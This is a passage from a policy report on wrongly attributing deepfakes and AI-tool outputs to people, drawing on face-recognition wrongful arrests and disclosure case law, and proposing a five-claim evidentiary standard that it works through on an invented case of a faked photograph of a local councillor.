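An innocent person may spend days in jail long before a judge considers any rule of evidence. Face recognition is the closest precedent, because police have long described its results as investigative leads. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. State police had searched driving licence photos using a poor still from the shop's security video, and the software returned Williams's photo. Detectives then put his photo in a line-up for a security contractor, who picked him though she had seen only the video and not the theft itself. He spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case.

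Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and accepted new rules:

- Police may not arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.
- Police may not hold such a line-up without independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
- Officers must have training in the software's errors, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
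- The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The ban on line-ups matters most, because it stops a witness from merely repeating the software's match. The equivalent for a school would be a ban on asking a teacher whether a story "sounds like" the pupil an AI model named. A federal court can enforce the Detroit agreement for four years, while most police policies lack court enforcement.

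Without such enforcement, officers often ignore the rules. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported on 23 police departments that kept detailed records of their use of the software. Fifteen had arrested people the software named, without any independent evidence connecting those people to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies. The newspaper counted eight wrongful arrests across the country. With later cases such as Robert Dillon's and that of the Florida father arrested in an undercover sting, more than a dozen are now public. That is a minimum, because defendants who never learn about the software can't report its mistakes.

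Many people arrested after a face match never learn that police used one, so a duty to disclose the candidate list is useless to them. The Post reported in 2024 that Miami police disclosed their use of the technology to only about one in 16 of the people they arrested after a match. Some departments concealed it with phrases such as "investigative means".

After an armed robbery, New Jersey investigators found no match for the suspect's picture, so they sent the video to the New York police, whose search produced Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses then picked his photo. His lawyers asked for the software's name, version and error rates, the original and any edited pictures, the other candidates with their scores, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused, but a New Jersey appeal court reversed that decision in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) because the defence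 needed the information to challenge the identification and suggest that someone else was guilty.

Someone accused of making a deepfake would need almost exactly the information on that list. But the ruling binds only New Jersey courts, and it came more than three years after Arteaga's arrest. He reportedly accepted a plea deal after almost four years in jail, so no jury heard a challenge to the match. Late disclosure does little for defendants who can go home sooner by pleading guilty.

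### Trade secrets and evasion

Companies may refuse disclosure to protect trade secrets. Courts have disagreed about such refusals in cases involving software that interprets DNA mixtures. In 2015 a California appeal court refused to give a murder defendant, Martell Chubbs, the source code of a program called TrueAllele. In 2021 a New Jersey court required the program's maker to let a defence expert examine the code under a protective order.

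A protective order allows a lawyer or expert to see confidential material but not to publish it or use it elsewhere. The terms matter because experts may refuse them. In the New Jersey case, the company had offered access only if the expert took notes by hand and accepted $1 million in liability for a leak, which few experts would risk.

Access to a program's code can reveal mistakes that ordinary testing misses. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's medical examiner to show a defence expert the code of its own DNA program. The expert found that the program discarded some data before calculating its result, without making this clear to users. The laboratory defended its results. The next year, the judge lifted the order keeping the code secret after ProPublica, a news organisation, asked to see it.

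Evasion is a stronger objection to outside testing of attribution tools than it was for DNA software. People can't change their genes to fool a program, but free access to a watermark detector helps them remove or forge marks. Most of what the accused needs, such as the number of accounts searched, the version used in March and the names of the next-closest matches, would be of little use to someone trying to evade the tool. The names raise a privacy problem, since those people are probably innocent too. A company can replace them with numbers and let the defence lawyer ask the court for a name if one matters.

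Only the key and the detector need close protection, and an expert can test them without having either. The expert could prepare a sealed batch of files that includes the disputed picture, damaged copies of it, and pictures from other services. The company would run the batch once, at the same settings, and hand over every result. The expert would learn how often the tool matches innocent accounts, while an evader would gain almost nothing from one run. If a company refuses even this, its match should not count against anyone.

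### When no court is involved

Schools, employers and platforms make most of these decisions without a judge who could issue a protective order. In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. The answer was yes, and he threatened to fail much of the class, though ChatGPT had no record that could answer the question. Some students cleared themselves with their documents' editing history, which the instructor had not been required to check before accusing them.

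Under *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), US public schools must tell pupils facing a short suspension what they are accused of, explain the evidence if they deny the charge, and let them give their side. The ruling doesn't guarantee a lawyer, an expert or the right to question witnesses. A school might meet the requirement to explain its evidence just by saying "The software identified you." Private schools don't have to meet this standard, though their contracts with parents may promise more.

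In Britain, a dismissal can be legally fair even if the employee turns out to be innocent. Tribunals ask whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds and investigated reasonably. The nurse can therefore argue that an employer who never asked what the 0.3 meant did not investigate reasonably. In most of the United States, an employer needs no good reason to dismiss someone.

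The person shown in a fake can also lose their position. In January 2024 a recording spread in which Eric Eiswert, a high school principal in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school system put him on leave, threats against his family led police to guard his home, and for about three months many people blamed him for remarks he never made. Experts found signs that the recording was synthetic, and in April police charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, who later took a plea without admitting guilt.

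Account bans can also destroy the evidence that would clear someone. In 2021 a San Francisco father photographed his son's swollen genitals for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse material. Google closed his account, which held his email, photos and phone number. The police decided no crime had occurred, but the investigator could not reach him because his phone and email no longer worked. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google still refused to restore the account. A person wrongly banned for making a fake could likewise lose the sign-in history and conversations that would show who made it.

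European law gives banned users more protection. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must explain a suspension and say whether it used automated tools. Larger platforms must also offer an appeal that is not decided by software alone, and users can take the dispute to an outside body, though its decisions are not binding. Compliance is doubtful. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not seem to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. If so, a user with proof that their account was stolen could not submit it with an appeal.

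The EU's general data protection law also restricts decisions that seriously affect people and are made solely by software. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score could itself count as such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A school that expels a pupil mainly because of a model's score might therefore break the law, even if the head teacher signs the letter.

No procedure protects people whom online crowds accuse. In January 2026 a masked US immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. People used AI to invent the face behind the mask, and the name Steve Grove began to circulate with the pictures. Two men with that name, the publisher of the city's main newspaper and a gun shop owner in Missouri, faced accusations, though neither was the agent.

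Officials can do similar harm with more authority, as the district attorney did at his press conference about Raffaela Spone. Britain restrains this better than the United States. In 2022 its Supreme Court held that people under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy until they are charged. The ruling would not have protected Spone, because police had already charged her, but it would protect someone who had only been identified by a tool.

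### Telling people and putting it right

A school, employer or platform that acts on an attribution should tell the accused person that it used a tool, which one, what the tool returned and who else received the result. The accused can then ask for the other material and knows whom to contact if the claim turns out to be unfounded. Police may have good reason to delay this, for example if a suspect might wipe a phone, but that reason ends once they have seized the phone. An organisation with no power to seize anything can first ask the relevant companies to preserve their records, then tell the person.

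The law often doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake, including the mistakes British internet companies make. A police report may remain even after a judge orders the authorities to expunge a case, as it did for the Florida father.

Redress can take decades even after everyone accepts that a system was faulty. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. In July 2026 campaigners were still complaining about its slow review of those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Sub-postmasters convicted on evidence from Capture, an older accounting program, are further behind. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the first of their cases had gone to the Court of Appeal and the Post Office was opposing it. The convicted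 woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

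## A proposed standard for attribution claims, applied to one case

An accused person can test a claim only if the accuser states it precisely. Police statements about fakes often don't make clear whether the suspect made the item, posted it, or merely held an account that someone else used. The standard below lists five claims investigators can choose from and the evidence each one needs. It is this report's own proposal, and no court, police force or standards body has adopted it. Much of it adapts rules that some American police forces already apply to face recognition.

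### Five claims

In a 2016 paper on cyberattacks, Herbert Lin separated the problems of identifying the machine behind an attack, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. Jia and colleagues want to do the same for synthetic media by attaching each piece of evidence to one narrow claim, so that nobody mistakes it for support for another.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What cannot support it alone | Permitted wording |
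|---|---|---|---|
| Tool claim: this tool made it | A valid signed record, or a watermark that fits the item, and a separate source showing that AI produced the part that matters | A detector score, a resemblance in style, an officer's eyesight | "This tool generated the envelope in the picture." |
| Account claim: this account requested it | The company's log of the request, a saved output that matches the circulating file, and a record from outside the company that fits | A user-level watermark, the closest match in a search, a similar prompt | "This account requested the picture at 21:41 British time." |
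| Posting claim: this account posted it first among known copies | The platform's own record of the post, and a dated list of where investigators looked for earlier ones | A screenshot, a central position in the network | "This account posted the earliest copy found by 13 July. Earlier copies may exist." |
| Person claim: this person used the account | Sign-in records checked against the original log, and evidence that it was this person and not someone else with access | The name on the account, the card that paid for it, an internet address | "This person was using the account when it requested the picture." |
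| Maker claim: this person made it knowing its use | Proof of the tool, account and person claims, and evidence of what the person knew when making it | The request itself, a motive, the harm that followed | "This person made the picture, knowing that someone would use it to deceive voters." |

The claims become harder to prove down the table, but they don't all build on one another. The posting claim concerns how an item spread, and it can be true of someone who has never used an AI tool. The person claim can apply to the account that generated the item or the account that posted it. If police prove that a woman was using the account that posted a picture, they can say that she posted it, but they have learned nothing about who made it.

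The evidence in the table is a minimum. A criminal court still needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and an employer may need much more than the minimum before dismissing someone.

Investigators should not add up points across the columns, because under the proposed standard a missing requirement means they can't make the claim, however strong the rest of the evidence is. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, scored three text watermarks on 12 criteria drawn from American evidence law and forensic guidance. One watermark scored 40 points out of 60, just enough to count as conditionally ready for court. Yet its detector missed 25 of 30 marked texts, and paraphrasing removed the mark from every text in which the detector had found it. The test was small, but it shows how high scores for qualities such as efficiency can hide a failure that should be decisive.

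A failed search for a mark also needs its own entry in the case file. Jia and colleagues distinguish a mark that was never issued, one that disappeared as the content circulated, and one that is present but no longer valid. An investigator who writes "no credentials" for all three may make it look as if an innocent person stripped a mark.

### Rules for the inquiry

1. An AI result is an investigative lead only. It can justify asking a company to preserve records. It can't justify an arrest, a suspension or a public accusation, since the tool may name somebody even when the maker is not on its list.
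2. Every claim needs at least one source that is independent of the tool that suggested it. A line-up built on a software match, as in the Dillon case, does not count.
3. The file records the alternatives, including the runners-up, everyone else with access, and the reasons why the leading suspect may be innocent. Writing those reasons down helps to counter confirmation bias.
4. The first statement of confidence stays in the file unchanged, with a note of exactly what the tool examined. Anyone can then spot confidence inflation.
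5. Every statement names the person's role precisely, as maker, first known poster, reposter or account holder, because the penalties can differ.
6. Nobody names a suspect publicly before the person claim is met, and then only in the role that the evidence supports. Raffaela Spone's name went round the world before any specialist had examined the video.
7. Whoever discovers an error logs it and tells the accused and everyone else who received the claim. Most people affected by errors in British communications data never find out.

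Several of these rules have precedents in face recognition. The New York Police Department's *Facial Recognition* policy (2026) does not allow a match alone to justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. The US Department of Justice advises officers to look at the top candidates on a list before focusing on one. Maryland law requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" before a match can support probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest. The ACLU of Maryland asked the state police to make clear that a line-up held after a match does not count as independent evidence. The ACLU (2024) calls such a line-up "essentially" rigged.

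Detroit has gone further, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) sets out. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve every face recognition lead, and officers must attach the report to any warrant request. The report must include the original picture, any enhancements, and a fixed warning that the result is not a positive identification and will always be false if the culprit's photo is not in the database. If the audit of past cases finds an arrest without independent evidence, the police must notify the prosecutor.

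An arrest in Fargo, North Dakota, shows why it matters to record what the tool examined. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over a fraud case in a city she says she has never visited. MPR News' *Fargo-Moorhead News* (2026) reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo had run pictures from fake IDs through face recognition software and sent the result to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed West Fargo had run the surveillance photos too. In WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure*, the police chief, David Zibolski, describes the result as "not an identification" but a potential suspect. A line stating which pictures the software had searched could have corrected the detectives' assumption.

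The Fargo Police Department's new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), requires an investigator to review such a case with a supervisor before it reaches a prosecutor. The supervisor must check that independent evidence supports the match. This step matters because officers in many departments have ignored rules that only told them to treat a match as a lead. Detroit treats violations of its own rules as major misconduct, punishable by dismissal.

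### A fake photograph of a councillor

Fakes of local politicians are common enough that British councils need advice about them. Local Government Lawyer reports that a fake video appeared to show York council's deputy leader, Pete Kilbane, handing cash to men in balaclavas. The following case is invented.

On Thursday 9 July 2026, a picture appears on a town's Facebook page. It shows a councillor taking an envelope of banknotes from a property developer, four days before she is due to vote on his housing scheme. She complains to the police the next morning. They soon have four pieces of evidence:

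- The picture contains a valid watermark from a company that runs an AI image service.
- The company traces it to an account that three flatmates, Owen, Farah and Luke, share. Owen pays for it.
- The earliest post that the police can find is by Janet, a retired bus driver, who received the picture in a group chat.
- A language model, given Janet's 40-word caption and asked who in the town wrote it, names a local blogger who has criticised the councillor for years.

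A careless inquiry could quickly mistake this for a plot. It could conclude that Owen made the picture because the account is in his name, that Janet launched it because she posted it first, and that the blogger wrote the caption and probably commissioned the fake because he has a grudge and the model named him. If the police then announced that they had identified the three people behind a deepfake, they would be wrong about Janet and the blogger and guessing about Owen.

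**The tool.** The watermark does not prove even the first claim. Someone may have copied it from another picture, a forgery that *ScopeBind* (2026) also considers, or used AI to retouch a real photograph.

The councillor remembers shaking the developer's hand at the opening of a playground, and the council's website still has a photograph of it from March. The photograph shows the same pose, coats and puddles, but no envelope. Fact-checkers at Full Fact used a similar method to find the original behind a fake video of the British MP George Freeman that circulated in 2025. They matched his outfit and background to a YouTube update from April 2020, according to Hello Rayo's *Fake AI video of Norfolk MP sparks police action*.

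So the police can say on the first day that somebody added an envelope to a council photograph. They don't need a suspect to say this, and the councillor needs them to say it urgently because the vote is on Monday. They have to wait a few days to say which tool was used, until the company finds the request.

The company's log contains one matching request. At 20:41 Coordinated Universal Time on Tuesday 7 July, a user uploaded the council's photograph and asked for an envelope of cash to be added. The saved result matches the circulating picture, apart from the effects of compression. The evidence now meets the standard for the tool claim.

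The watermark and the log come from the same company. Jia and colleagues recommend grouping evidence that shares an issuer, because one fault could affect all of it. The police therefore look for a record from outside the company. The internet provider confirms that the sign-in came from the flat's broadband, which is in Luke's name, and Owen's bank lists the flat as Owen's address. This meets the standard for the account claim, so the police may say that this account requested the picture, but not yet that Owen did.

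**The first post.** Facebook's records show that Janet posted the picture at 21:10 on 9 July. The police search Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit until 13 July and find no earlier copy. But Janet shows them on her phone that the picture arrived at 19:52 in a neighbours' chat, labelled as forwarded. The neighbour who sent it had received it in a football club's chat, where messages disappear after a day.

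The neighbour is now the first known poster and Janet is a reposter, though hers is still the earliest public copy that the police have found. Janet thought the picture was real, which matters because, as the LGA's *A guide to disinformation for local councillors* explains, the British offence of false communications applies to people who know that what they send is false and intend it to cause more than trivial harm.

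**The person.** All three flatmates know the password. The picture is in the downloads folder of a laptop in the living room, which they all use under the same profile. The request came at 21:41 British time, when all three say they were at home. Luke's shift at a supermarket ended at 21:00, so an officer who forgot the time difference would wrongly rule him out.

Suppose the police are 95% sure of the tool claim and 95% sure of the account claim, and have no reason to suspect one of the three flatmates more than the others. The probability that Owen made the picture is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 1/3, or about 30%. The fact that Owen pays for the account does not raise this probability, because the other two used it as freely as he did. The person claim fails, and the police may say only that someone using the flat's laptop requested the picture.

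The maker claim fails as a result. It would be in doubt even if one flatmate confessed to typing the request, because nobody knows how the picture left the flat. One flatmate may have made it as a joke and another sent it to the football chat.

**The blogger.** The model's answer gives the police a reason to check whether the blogger has any link to the post, but not to question him as a suspect. Desai and colleagues found that the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly identified who wrote 79% of comments on a Reddit forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% on a forum about anthropology. Nobody has measured its accuracy on 40-word captions from a town's Facebook page. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recommends combining several methods and not relying solely on AI-text detection when the stakes are high.

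The police run the model again with an open question, and it names the blogger in only three of five runs. They then ask Janet, who says she wrote the caption herself and took its best phrase from his latest article. The article contains the phrase, which is why the model named him. Even a correct answer would have shown only who wrote the caption, not who made the picture.

The file keeps all five runs and the reason for excluding him. Nobody outside the inquiry hears his name.

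### The written finding

The police could close the inquiry with this statement:

> Someone used an AI image service to add an envelope of cash to a photograph that the council published in March 2026. We are highly confident of this because we have the original photograph and the company's record of the edit. The request came from an account shared by three adults, at 21:41 British time on 7 July. We do not know who was using the account, and we accuse none of them. The earliest public copy we found appeared on Facebook at 21:10 on 9 July. The person who posted it had received it in a private chat, and we have no evidence that this person made the picture or knew it was false. We searched four platforms until 13 July, and earlier copies may exist. If new evidence requires it, we will correct this finding and tell everyone who has received it.

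This result could change if Farah's phone contained a message to Luke, sent at 21:43 on 7 July, that read "Look what I made, don't send it to anyone". The person claim would then be met for her, but the maker claim would still fail, because the message suggests that she did not intend anybody to use the picture against the councillor. If Luke then sent the picture to the football chat, the police would have to investigate his knowledge and intent rather than hers.

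### Objections to a strict standard

The finding will disappoint the councillor, because one of three people probably faked the picture and nobody faces any consequences. Victims of sexual fakes have more reason to object, because they may have to live or work near someone who made one.

However, a victim can get much of what they need, such as having a picture removed, without anyone knowing who made it. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours, without the victim having to name anyone. The UK government's *Online disinformation and AI threat guidance for electoral candidates and officials* tells candidates to report a fake to the platform and to their party, which can pass it on to the police. Every British police force has an adviser for elected officials, whom the councillor could contact if the picture led to threats.

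Correction can be just as quick. Before the local elections of May 2026, the UK's Electoral Commission began testing software that looks for political deepfakes, with a person reviewing every possible one. *Fighting the Fakes* (Eichler, 2026) quotes the commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, as saying that its role is to ensure that the right organisations hear quickly, "the evidence is preserved", and the public has accurate information. The commission can do this without identifying a suspect, but it has no power to make platforms remove content and depends on others to act.

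Naming the maker may also bring less redress than victims expect. The person who made the Freeman video said publicly that it was meant to show how poorly people distinguish fact from fiction. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police found the video did not meet the legal test for a crime. Suing for defamation is expensive, and the accounts behind political fakes are often anonymous. Looser rules about accusation would not have removed the obstacles that IBTimes UK describes in the Grok cases, such as unanswered requests to X, because these arose long before anyone had to decide how much proof was enough.

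The remedy can depend on which claim investigators have proved. Once they prove the account claim, the AI company can suspend the flatmates' account. Two innocent people would lose access to an image generator, a small harm compared with a criminal accusation. Once investigators prove the posting claim, the page's administrators can ask Janet to delete the picture and post a correction, without treating her as a forger.

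This standard puts urgent steps first because careful inquiries are slow, and a fake can swing a vote in a weekend or drive a teenager to harm herself. Within hours, investigators can publish the original, ask companies to preserve records and ask platforms to remove the picture. If someone is in danger, police can check on that person using a lead that would be far too weak for an arrest. If a fake contains a credible threat, they may also have to visit a possible suspect on thin evidence. Before the visit, they should compare every identifier with the original log, and when they arrive they should say that they are following a lead.

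Some cases will still go unresolved because of the rules. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports nine searches in one year, only one of which produced a lead. The figure does not measure how many crimes went unsolved because officers searched less. Similarly, a school that waits for an AI company's records may not be able to discipline anyone before the term ends.

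The objection that strict standards favour skilled makers is partly right. There will rarely be enough evidence to support even the account claim against someone who runs an open model at home, removes the marks and posts through a stranger's connection. Lowering the standard would seldom catch such a person, because the tools would still have little to link them to the content. It would lead to more accusations against people whose writing or accounts happened to look similar.

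Shared accounts are a harder problem. The flatmates have not hidden anything, and whoever made the picture escapes by staying silent. If police charged the person who paid for the account in 100 cases like this, they would charge about 30 makers and 70 innocent people. Refusing to charge on that basis protects the 70, but it also gives anyone planning a fake a reason to share a password.

The objection also holds for a woman who suspects that her former partner made a fake picture of her. Removing the picture won't stop him from making another, and she may need his name to get a court order against him. Family courts in England can grant protective orders on the balance of probabilities, so she may succeed with evidence that would not support a prosecution. She still has to link him to the picture or to other abuse, and she may be unable to if the AI company has deleted its records or he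 ran the model on his own computer.
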